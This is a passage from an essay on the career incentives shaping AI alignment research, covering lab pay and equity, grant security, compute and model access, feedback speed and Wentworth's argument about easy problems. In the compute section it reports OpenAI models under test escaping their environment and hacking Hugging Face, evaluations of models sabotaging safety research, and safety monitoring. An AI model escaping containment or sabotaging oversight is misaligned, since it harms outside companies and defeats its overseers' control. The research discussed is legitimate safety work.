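If pay is decisive, employers outside the labs should be able to keep researchers by paying more. The labs' job advertisements are only indirect evidence on this. Anthropic raised the midpoint of its advertised salary range for alignment roles by about 30% between January and March, which suggests that it was competing hard for these researchers. But it may have been competing with other labs, in which case the raise is weak evidence about what would keep someone at a non-profit. A non-profit could provide better evidence by raising its salaries and recording how many candidates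 still chose a lab, and why.

### Equity and the cost of leaving

OpenAI and Anthropic offer equity, meaning a stake in the company, as well as salary. An employee receives a grant of shares, or of units that later become shares, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments. American technology companies commonly spread this over four years, and many hold back the first instalment until the employee has stayed a year. Total compensation is salary, bonus and the value of these shares together, so the advertised salary ranges understate what lab employees earn, by an amount that outsiders can't calculate.

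Suppose a researcher joins a lab and receives shares worth $800,000, which vest in equal monthly instalments over four years. After 18 months the researcher owns shares originally worth $300,000 and would lose the other $500,000 by resigning. If the share price has tripled by then, the unvested shares are worth $1.5 million. The $50,000 that vests each month is then more than a $425,000 salary, which comes to about $35,000 a month.

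In this example, the cost of leaving rose by $1 million without the lab raising anyone's pay. A rival lab could compensate the researcher with a grant of its own shares. A non-profit has no shares to offer, so it would have to make up the difference in salary, which few could afford. If the share price halves instead, the unvested shares are worth $250,000, and the researcher has less reason to stay.

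Equity attracts people to labs and discourages them from returning to a university or non-profit. It shouldn't have much effect on transfers within a lab, because an employee who changes teams normally keeps the same shares and vesting schedule. But it may keep someone at the company after a reassignment they dislike. For example, an alignment researcher whose team closes can accept a post-training job and keep vesting, or leave and lose their unvested shares.

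#### Selling the shares

Employees can't easily sell shares in a private company, even after the shares have vested. Some companies hold tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. If it doesn't let former employees sell, staff have another reason to stay until the next offer.

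Investors expect OpenAI and Anthropic to list on the stock market, which would let employees sell their shares to anyone, usually after a waiting period of a few months. Some might then leave, because selling vested shares would let them accept a lower salary or fund a few years of their own research. In the months before a listing, the prospect of selling is a reason to stay. Many departures to slower agendas after a listing would suggest that money had been holding people back. If few left, they may have wanted to do lab work all along, or their unvested shares may still have been worth too much to give up.

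Some people leave despite having unvested equity. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before his had vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. One resignation can't show how common this is. Reporters write about researchers who give up money on principle, while employees who stay for their shares have little reason to announce it.

### Could lab employees fund the work they leave behind?

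Defenders of lab careers have a reply to the charge that high pay drains the field: a lab employee can donate part of the difference and pay for other people's research. Suppose the employee earns S and an outside researcher costs C. The gap between them is S − C. If the employee gives away half of it, the number of researchers the donation supports is

N = (S − C) / 2C.

The donation pays for one full researcher when S is three times C. The table gives N for salaries in the middle of the advertised ranges and for three assumed costs.

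| Lab employee's salary | Outside researcher costs $100,000 | Costs $150,000 | Costs $200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $347,500 (OpenAI, alignment) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| $425,000 (Anthropic, alignment) | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| $440,000 (OpenAI, post-training) | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $675,000 (Anthropic, Code RL) | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

If an outside researcher's salary is $150,000, a typical employee on Anthropic's alignment team could cover nearly all of it and still keep $287,500 before tax. But an employer also pays payroll taxes, rent and administration. If these add 40%, the researcher costs $210,000 and the same donation covers about two-thirds of that. American donors can generally deduct gifts to a registered charity but not gifts to an individual, so funding an independent researcher costs the donor more after tax unless the money passes through a charity.

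Donated shares could support more people. If the employee with the $800,000 grant gives away half of it once it has vested, the $400,000 would pay a researcher earning $150,000 a year for about 2.7 years, or for 8 years if the share price has tripled. Anthropic offers optional matching of donated equity. If it matched the gift one for one, these figures would double to 5.3 and 16 years. OpenAI lists donation matching among the benefits it may provide. However, a non-profit can't pay salaries with shares it can't sell, so much of this money may not be available until a tender offer or a listing.

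The arithmetic is favourable enough that the argument depends on other questions, including whether employees actually donate. A matching scheme shows that a company is willing to support donations, but not how many employees make them. People who join a lab intending to donate may give less after they buy a house or have children. They may also change their minds about which research deserves the money. An employee who has come to favour experiments on existing models will probably not fund agent foundations.

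Whether slower agendas are short of money or people also matters. Agent foundations had only 8 FTEs in McAleese's count, so a Code RL engineer who gave away half the pay gap could increase the field by about a fifth, but only if there were someone capable to hire. If the person who left was one of a handful who understood a particular problem, a donation can't replace them quickly. Money can pay for training, but that takes years and needs experienced mentors, who are among the people the labs are hiring.

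The case for joining a lab and donating is strongest for people who were never going to do theory. An engineer who would otherwise have worked on ordinary software takes nobody away from agent foundations by joining a lab, so the donation is a gain for the field. When an established theorist leaves, the field loses a research programme, and even a generous donation may only fund a beginner. Critics of the labs would add that if an employee's work speeds up the development of dangerous systems, a donation has to make up for that harm before it does any good.

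### Contracts, grants and security

Lab jobs have no planned end date, but they offer little legal protection. OpenAI employs its post-training staff at will, so under American law it can dismiss them at any time for any lawful reason. It also reserves the right to change base pay and other compensation because of an individual's performance, the company's results or market conditions. Staff therefore cannot count on earning the advertised salary for four years.

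Researchers' topics are even less secure than their jobs. In its advertisement for Alignment Oversight, OpenAI looked for people who enjoy an environment "where priorities shift as models and evidence change". Researchers can keep their employer and salary but lose the question they came to study. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers faced this when the company disbanded their team.

A research grant normally pays for a named project, so the holder can keep working on a question that a company might have dropped, but the funding ends whether or not the question has been answered. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is one source of grants for researchers outside the labs, and funders sometimes offer computing power as well. Even established researchers can have trouble staying funded, as Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, found when he had to look for support.

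Grant length matters most for work that takes years. Suppose a project in agent foundations needs five years and the researcher has an 80% chance of renewing each grant. With one-year grants, the project needs four renewals, and the chance of getting them all is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With two-year grants, it needs two renewals, and the chance is 64%. The researcher is much more likely to have to stop early with one-year grants, even though the chance of each renewal is the same.

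A higher salary can make up for some of this insecurity. Ignoring tax, someone who earns $425,000 and lives on $150,000 can save almost two years of living expenses each year. A grant holder on $150,000 has much less to fall back on if the grant isn't renewed. For researchers with dependants or visas that depend on an employer, job security can matter more than salary. Funders of slower agendas can't match the labs' pay, but they could offer longer grants and decide on renewals well before the money runs out. This would leave them less flexible, because they would be committing money to projects that may fail.

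## Compute and access to models

Besides pay, frontier labs attract researchers with compute, which is time on the specialised processors that train and run AI models. In *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI*, Epoch AI estimated from the electric power of OpenAI's data centres that the company had as much compute as about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia processor. The four-week reinforcement learning run at the Allen Institute for AI used 200 processors. If those were H100s, OpenAI could have done about 8,500 such runs at once, though it needs much of its compute to serve customers.

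### What each kind of research needs

| Research | Compute | Access to models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post-training for a release | Repeated training runs on a large model | Weights of the newest model, plus the lab's data and tests |
| Debate experiments with existing models | Little | Permission to send questions to a strong model |
| Debate experiments that train the debaters | Large training runs | Weights, or a service that trains the model |
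| Theory of scalable oversight | Almost none | None |
| Agent foundations | Almost none | None |

A post-training team trains the same model many times with different data, reward models and settings, because nobody can predict which combination will work best. The Allen Institute's run took 134,400 processor-hours, which would cost about $336,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Ten attempts would cost about $3.4 million. Frontier labs train larger models, so their runs presumably cost much more.

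Human judges can cost far more than compute in a debate experiment. Suppose a researcher tries four versions of debate on each of 500 questions and shows the 2,000 debates to human judges. If the models read and write 40,000 tokens (pieces of words) per debate, at an average of $5 per million tokens, the compute costs $400. If each judgement takes 20 minutes and judges earn $30 an hour, the judges cost $20,000. The researcher could run this study from a university, given a budget for the judges.

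Training the debaters to win over 500,000 debates would cost $100,000 at the same price per debate, not counting the cost of updating the model. Human judges would need about 167,000 hours, so the researcher would have to train a model to replace them, as developers do in RLHF. Someone who wants to know whether debate still favours the truth after both sides have been heavily trained therefore has a good reason to join a lab.

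Theorists need little computing power, so they have much less reason than experimenters to join a lab for it. A theorist might want an unreleased model as a mathematical assistant, and this could become a stronger reason to join as models get better at proofs. For now, compute mainly attracts experimenters to labs, along with newcomers who haven't settled on a subject, and it probably explains very few departures from agent foundations.

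### Access to closed models

A researcher outside the labs who has enough money can rent processors, but can't buy access to the internals of a closed model, which the developer lets people use without giving them a copy. Some experiments may need the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) or its checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). Others need the training data, or a version without safety training that will answer questions the public version refuses.

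Even organisations that labs invite to test models seldom get full access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers often get only black-box access, and have days rather than weeks to use it. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

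Access also varies between labs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. A doctoral student is unlikely to get access that a government institute lacks.

Even labs that aren't hostile to outside research have reasons to limit access to their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester could work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, or leak details that help people get past its safeguards. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think labs could manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts, as other industries do with auditors.

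Without access to a model, outside researchers can't run some of the experiments that might help explain its behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes ways to find out why. In one, researchers would train the model on invented documents until it believed that hacking an outside company would lead to an investigation and possibly to its own deletion, then see whether it still attacked. Outside researchers could write the documents, but they would need OpenAI's permission to train the model on them.

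#### Outsiders working inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these outside organisations can get checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. METR's assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Access to such materials was previously a reason to take a job at the lab.

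The arrangement is small, however. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, though not simply because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. The terms suit people who check a lab's claims but offer little to a researcher who wants to spend three years on their own question.

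Access may also appeal to people who would never use a lab's compute. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (June 2026), Hashim described economists and philosophers leaving universities for labs and suggested that access "may be even more tempting than money". One recruit, the former White House adviser Dean Ball, argued that decisions inside the companies would matter more to the future of AI than most people realise. The recruits are mostly experts on society and policy, and Hashim was giving a journalist's impression, but the same reasoning could persuade an alignment theorist who wants to influence what a lab does.

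### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

Joining a lab doesn't guarantee a researcher much compute. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, trained with the help of scalable oversight, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The team was therefore pursuing a slower agenda in the form that needs the most compute.

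OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). But OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the promise did not clearly reserve all of the compute for the new team.

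The size of the promise was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with about six people familiar with the team. One said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year.

The promise also applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the total would be 27 times larger after three years. The promised compute would then be 0.7% of OpenAI's total on the generous reading, which is 20% of the 2023 amount each year, and 0.2% on the 5% reading. The 2023 amount could be larger if OpenAI counted processors it had ordered but not yet received.

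All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the 2023 amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra processors, known as "flex" compute, for new projects that came up between budgets. According to the sources, leadership routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

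The team still published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. The sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he never went back to work there.

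Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Explaining his decision publicly, Leike said that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its "core priorities", that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people.

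Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or shares. OpenAI didn't answer his questions. Leike's remarks under his own name support the claim that compute was short, but they don't confirm the details of the refusals. If most of the promised compute was due in the last year, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team, although the team could no longer receive the rest.

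Even with these doubts, the case shows that a lab safety team must compete for compute within its own company. Processors training the next release can't also run oversight experiments, and managers choose between these uses every quarter. A post-training team can point to a product customers will soon use, while the Superalignment team was preparing for systems that did not exist. Kahn didn't report which projects received the compute the team had asked for, so some of it may have gone to other research rather than to products.

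A safety researcher who cares a lot about compute has some reason to work closer to the next model release. Kahn did not report where the 25 reassigned people went. Leike took his line of research to Anthropic, which suggests that a compute shortage at one lab can send an established researcher to another lab instead of into post-training.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and explained their own view of safety, which prioritized testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. They called for "a very tight feedback loop". That preference would have directed compute away from the team's longer-term ideas even without commercial pressure.

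### How labs divide their compute

Anthropic published a more direct measure in September 2026. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week that July went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when the compute served safety and capability equally. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also cautioned that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

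The 6% figure is weak evidence because it covers one week at one company and no outsider had checked it. It also excludes the compute used to serve customers, so safety research must have had a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute. Post-training is hard to assign to one category, since the same run can make a model both safer and more useful.

Even a small share of a lab's compute can be a lot for each safety researcher. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. If 6% of that had gone to safety, the total would have been about $246 million, or about $6 million for each of the 40 FTEs that McAleese counted. Split among 200 people, it would have been about $1.2 million each. A lab safety researcher may feel short of compute compared with the post-training team while having far more than anyone at a university.

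In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the company's 20% promise of 2023. The monitoring is an ongoing use of compute and does not give alignment researchers more compute for experiments.

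Comparing compute use across labs would require common rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow what labs are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log the hours and purpose of every job on its processors and publish the totals. Someone would still have to decide whether training a model to follow instructions better counts as capability research.

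A lab that wants to use more compute for safety must take it from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of that choice. Taking compute from customers leaves the release dates of new models unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety researchers more time. In the versions Gan tested, committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work sacrifices little, unless the safety work also advances capability. RLHF did advance capability, so keeping a promise like OpenAI's might sacrifice little for some kinds of safety work and a lot for others. The result depends on assumed values for risk and for what customers lose, and no lab has tested it.

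### What researchers can do outside the labs

Several developments have reduced the advantage of working at a frontier lab, the most important being open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough processors can study their internal workings and train them further. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap hardly matters for a debate experiment, where the debaters mainly need to know more than the judge.

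Most developers of open-weight models don't publish the training data or intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can study a finished model's behavior but can't trace it to the part of training that produced it. The Allen Institute publishes both, but its models are less capable than the ones frontier labs sell. Findings from them may not hold for frontier models.

Researchers can also pay a company to train a model on its own processors. They supply the data and sometimes the program that scores the answers. Some services work with open-weight models and others with closed ones. Researchers outside the labs ran the first experiments on emergent misalignment by using OpenAI's paid service to train GPT-4o on insecure code. But the company decides which models to offer and may refuse data that looks harmful. Refusals would be a particular problem for anyone who wants to build a misbehaving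 model on purpose.

Some fellowships and government grants, such as the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, come with compute. At $2.50 an hour, a $50,000 compute award would buy 20,000 processor-hours, enough to keep eight processors busy for about 15 weeks. That would cover many experiments on small models and large-scale tests of existing models. The same award would pay for about four days of the Allen Institute's four-week run. Funders could draw some experimenters away from labs by adding compute to grants, but the money and the length of the grant matter more to theorists.

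Even well-funded outsiders can't run some experiments. A grant doesn't give them the right to retrain a particular closed model, or to test an oversight method on an unreleased one. They also can't track how a behaviour develops during a frontier lab's training run unless the lab invites them. To find out whether a different reward model would have prevented a failure like the attack on Hugging Face, a researcher would need the lab's data, its checkpoints and probably several large training runs, and hardly anyone outside the lab's staff can get all of them.

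## Speed of results and the risk of having nothing to show

Compute also affects how soon a researcher learns whether an idea works. Someone on a post-training team can change the training data, retrain the model and compare test scores within days or weeks. A theorist trying to define what it means for two different minds to have the same goal may work for a year before finding that the definition fails.

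A short experiment cycle makes it easier to become good at the job, because each result corrects the researcher's sense of what works. Someone who runs 26 experiments a year gets that feedback about every two weeks. Colleagues can see the progress too, since a higher score needs little explanation. At each review, the researcher usually has something to report to a manager or funder, even if it is only a list of methods that failed. A theorist also learns from failed attempts, but if a year's proofs all fail, a reviewer can't easily tell that the theorist was working.

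### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A post-training researcher runs one experiment every two weeks, and each has a 30% chance of a usable result. A theorist has a 10% chance of a usable result each year.

| | Post-training researcher | Theorist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected results per year | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no result in 12 weeks | 12% | 98% |
| Chance of no result in a year | about 0.01% | 90% |
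| Chance of no result in five years | practically zero | 59% |

A newcomer on a 12-week fellowship has time for six post-training experiments, and the chance that all six fail is 0.7⁶, or 12%. The chance that a theorist finishes the same fellowship without a result is 0.9 raised to the power 12/52, or 98%. About 88% of the experimenters and 2% of the theorists would therefore have a result to put in their next application.

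Over a year, the post-training researcher expects 7.8 results and the theorist 0.1. For their work to have equal expected value, the theorist's result must be worth 78 times as much as one post-training result. A proof that a self-improving system will keep its original goal could matter far more than 78 improvements to a chatbot. But researchers are rewarded with credit, pay and job offers, and nobody offers a theorist 78 times as much of those. Career incentives can therefore favour post-training even when both kinds of work are equally valuable to the world.

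Risk aversion widens the gap, because most people would rather have a few modest successes than a small chance of a spectacular one. Suppose a researcher's satisfaction rises with the square root of the total value of their results, so that four results feel only twice as good as one. This person would then be indifferent between the two careers only if the theorist's result were worth about 760 post-training results.

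A yearly review can make the gap impossible to close. If the reviewer asks only whether the researcher produced something that year, the post-training researcher almost always passes and the theorist fails nine times out of ten. A more valuable eventual result wouldn't help the theorist, because the reviewer gives no extra credit for value. The theorist would pass three such reviews in a row once in a thousand attempts.

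The example leaves out some things that would narrow the gap. Theorists get partial results, such as a lemma or a proof that one approach can't work, and a well-informed reviewer will count them. The six experiments also aren't independent. If they all rest on the same mistaken idea, they will probably all fail, so the chance of ending the fellowship with nothing to show is higher than 12%. And some "usable" results will be too small to matter. Still, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Doubling the theorist's chance to 20% a year halves the multiple to 39, and the theorist would still have a 95% chance of nothing to show after 12 weeks.

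### How people respond when only some work is measured

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which considers an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their example was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as encouraging curiosity.

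In a simple version of the model, an employer pays a wage of αx + β, where x is measured output, α is the bonus per unit and β is a fixed salary. The employee divides their attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one, which are equally tiring per hour. Only the measured task earns a bonus, so any positive α pulls attention towards it. If the employer needs both tasks done, the best α may be zero, even though one task is easy to measure and the employee would respond to a bonus. This assumes that people on a fixed salary will still do a reasonable amount of work. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on every other task that competes for the same person's time.

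A safety researcher at a lab might have to raise a model's score on a test for flattery and also work out whether the test would catch flattery in a much more capable model. The score is easy to report, but the second question may have no clear answer for years. The salaries in the labs' job advertisements look like Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, but bonuses, promotions and extra compute can act as performance pay, their α, if managers award them for visible results.

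Their remedy is for the employer to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. OpenAI's Superalignment team tried something similar, since its members had a job separate from product work. But the separation was incomplete because they still had to ask for compute alongside teams with results to show.

The model fits one employer better than it fits the whole field. It assumes a manager who knows what work is needed and sets one employee's pay, but nobody sets the pay of all alignment researchers. Most newcomers also choose between jobs rather than dividing their hours between theory and post-training. The mechanism can still operate if fellowships, funders and labs all reward the same visible results, but Holmstrom and Milgrom didn't test that.

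#### When early failure should be tolerated

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asked how an employer should pay someone to try new methods instead of familiar ones. He found that the best scheme tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. It also requires job security and timely feedback.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A researcher has two attempts at a problem. The familiar method works half the time, so using it twice gives an average of 1.00 successes. There is also a new method, which is equally likely to be sound, in which case it works 80% of the time, or useless, in which case it never works. Its chance of working on the first attempt is therefore only 40%. But if it works once, the researcher knows it is sound and can use it again. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the familiar method. The average number of successes is

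0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02,

which makes the new method slightly better overall, despite being worse at first.

Now suppose the employer dismisses anyone whose first attempt fails. The new method then averages 0.72 successes and the familiar one 0.75, so a sensible researcher sticks with the familiar method. Delayed feedback has the same effect. If the researcher has to start the second attempt before learning the result of the first, no plan that includes the new method averages more than 0.9 successes.

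Manso's result supports both sides of the argument about career incentives in alignment. Annual reviews that punish failure will discourage people from trying unusual approaches, as critics suspect. But quick feedback also makes it safer to explore, because people can abandon a bad idea early. Theorists get little quick feedback, so job security would solve only part of their problem.

Manso also suggested stock options with long vesting periods as one way to pay executives for innovation. Shares in a frontier lab have some of the same properties, since they keep vesting after a failed project and gain value with the whole company. A lab that left its theorists alone could therefore give them better conditions for risky work than a one-year grant would. In later laboratory experiments, participants explored more when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than when they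 earned a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay, though a threat of dismissal could undo the benefit.

#### Evidence from biology

The best evidence from working scientists comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares two ways of funding biomedical research. It studied investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity that funds people instead of projects, for five years at a time. The institute usually treats the first renewal leniently, and if it ends someone's funding, it phases the money out over two years. Scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health, the American government's main funder of medical research, generally have to propose a specific project and show results to get the grant renewed.

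The charity picks outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison with other scientists would overstate the benefits of its approach. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records most resembled the investigators', and compared changes in the two groups' output. They estimated that an appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

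The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. The number of weak papers should not have risen like this if the charity had simply picked people who were about to do well, which suggests that the scientists took more risks. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe short-term failure will not be punished.

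Applying this to agent foundations takes some caution. The charity's support was generous as well as patient, so money and prestige may explain part of the effect. Its investigators had already proved themselves, whereas a funder of alignment theory often has to judge people with no track record. Biologists can also run experiments that show them they are wrong, and patient funding may do less for researchers who lack that kind of feedback.

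### Wentworth's argument that the field works where progress is easy

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of natural abstractions, applied a similar idea to alignment in December 2024. He argued that most researchers work on problems where they can make progress, whether or not those problems must be solved to prevent disaster for humanity. He compared them to the man in the old joke who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where he can see.

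The first of his two explanations is selection, which he illustrated with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results. He is encouraged, and funders keep supporting him. After many such cases, most people in the field are like Bob, even though nobody decided that Bob's problem was more important.

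The same thing can happen to ideas inside a company. Wentworth imagined a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly and hears from two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is so hard that the company has to stop racing. The company could, with some stretching, read the other's view as permission to continue. The chief executive adopts the second view as the company's official approach to safety.

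Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. A third newcomer, Carol, realises that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how anyone could solve the problem without trusting them. She sees no way to begin, so she turns back to something easier and finds a justification afterwards. Wentworth thought that arguing against her justification would achieve little, since she would find another.

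He proposed recruiting people with about the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, who he thought could see how to approach the hard problems. He wanted them to form a community largely separate from the existing field, so that they would reward each other's progress on those problems. He blamed the shortage of such people on university clubs that recruit ordinary science undergraduates. A commenter answering from the perspective of MATS, an alignment research fellowship, disputed this, saying that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates.

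The selection argument is stronger than the psychological one. It doesn't depend on any claim about people's motives, and it fits the headcounts, in which slower agendas stayed small while the field grew. But as Wentworth conceded, it doesn't show that the popular work is worthless, because easy problems would attract more people whether or not they were the right ones. His case against that work depends on separate technical arguments, which he chose not to repeat. The story also explains why theory is small better than it explains why anyone joins a post-training team, since Alice leaves for governance.

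Wentworth's examples also don't match the division between post-training and slower agendas. He thinks Bob, who works on debate, has chosen an easy problem. Debate experiments give quick results, but proving when debate works could take as long as anything in agent foundations.

### Replies to Wentworth

Several people replied that fast feedback is how researchers find out they are wrong. One commenter called theoretical agent foundations a castle in the clouds. The commenter said that early arguments about AI risk relied on analogies with evolution and on assumptions, such as unlimited computing power, that did not fit neural networks, and that the field's great mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. Another warned that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking their reasoning against reality.

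Other researchers defended the assumptions by pointing out that mathematicians and computer scientists often study the limit of infinite resources, and that machine learning has theorems of this kind too. A theory can be useful despite a simplifying assumption, but someone still has to find out whether its conclusion holds without that assumption, and theorists have few ways to do that.

What researchers get feedback on matters as much as how quickly they get it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts capabilities work with alignment work. Developers can make a model more capable by training it, measuring the ability they want and trying again. Alignment researchers need to know whether a powerful deployed system will do something harmful, and they can't safely find out by letting it try. They have to use substitutes, such as tests for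 honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much those reveal.

A post-training researcher can learn within days whether a method lowers a model's score for deception, but learning whether that score predicts deception in a far more capable system could take years. Fast feedback corrects mistakes about the method but may do nothing to correct mistakes about what the score predicts. It is still useful, because a method that fails on today's models is unlikely to work on later ones. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing has corrected poor judgement in much of science. They think it works well in physics but less well in psychology, where firm tests are harder. They worry that in alignment, the decisive correction might arrive only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

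Wentworth's critics also questioned whether anyone knows which problems are hard. Theorists list quite different problems, so a newcomer who refuses to give up may spend a decade on an irrelevant one. One commenter guessed that stubbornness had historically wasted as much effort as the preference for easy problems. Another thought Wentworth's example was unfair to debate, since no theorem shows that debate must fail, and Alice may have abandoned her own problem at the first serious obstacle.

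A further objection came from the history of machine learning. For years, some language specialists dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, and many researchers thought that simply building bigger models was uninteresting, but bigger models brought enormous progress. Wentworth answered that it is normal for a field to be full of weak work, and that he objected to the weakest alignment work being the most popular. He judged research by whether it would still be useful once people had solved the rest of the problem.

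That exchange ended in partial agreement about interpretability. Wentworth said it might be on track to handle the central problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. Interpretability is also one of the largest areas of safety research in McAleese's count, and its researchers can run quick experiments. So at least one popular area with fast feedback passes, or nearly passes, Wentworth's test.

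#### Why patience is hard to fund

Supporters of slow research have a good historical case, since Darwin and Einstein each worked for years on their main ideas before they had publishable results. But a funder can't back everyone who has produced nothing. Suppose a funder thinks a theorist is equally likely to be promising, with a 10% chance of a result each year, or to be following a hopeless idea that will never produce one. After the funder has paid five years of salary and seen no results, the chance that the theorist is promising has fallen only from 50% to 37%.

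A post-training manager finds out much sooner whether a new researcher is good than a manager of slower research does. Suppose the researcher is equally likely to be good, with a 30% success rate per experiment, or poor, with a 10% rate. If the first six experiments fail, the chance that the researcher is good falls to 18% after 12 weeks. Even an employer who values both kinds of work equally therefore has a reason to prefer post-training, where hiring mistakes show up earlier.

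One commenter blamed their burnout on a mindset of chasing papers. A second recognised the feeling and said they would have stopped chasing papers sooner if not for short grants, which require visible progress. A third had worked alone and without funding on the hardest version of the problem several times, and burned out each time. These people chose to comment on a post about the subject, so their accounts can't show how common the experience is, but they do suggest that some researchers want to do slower work and find it too hard to sustain. Another commenter said people also gave up on agent foundations because of the pessimism of MIRI, which pioneered the field.

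### Automated alignment researchers

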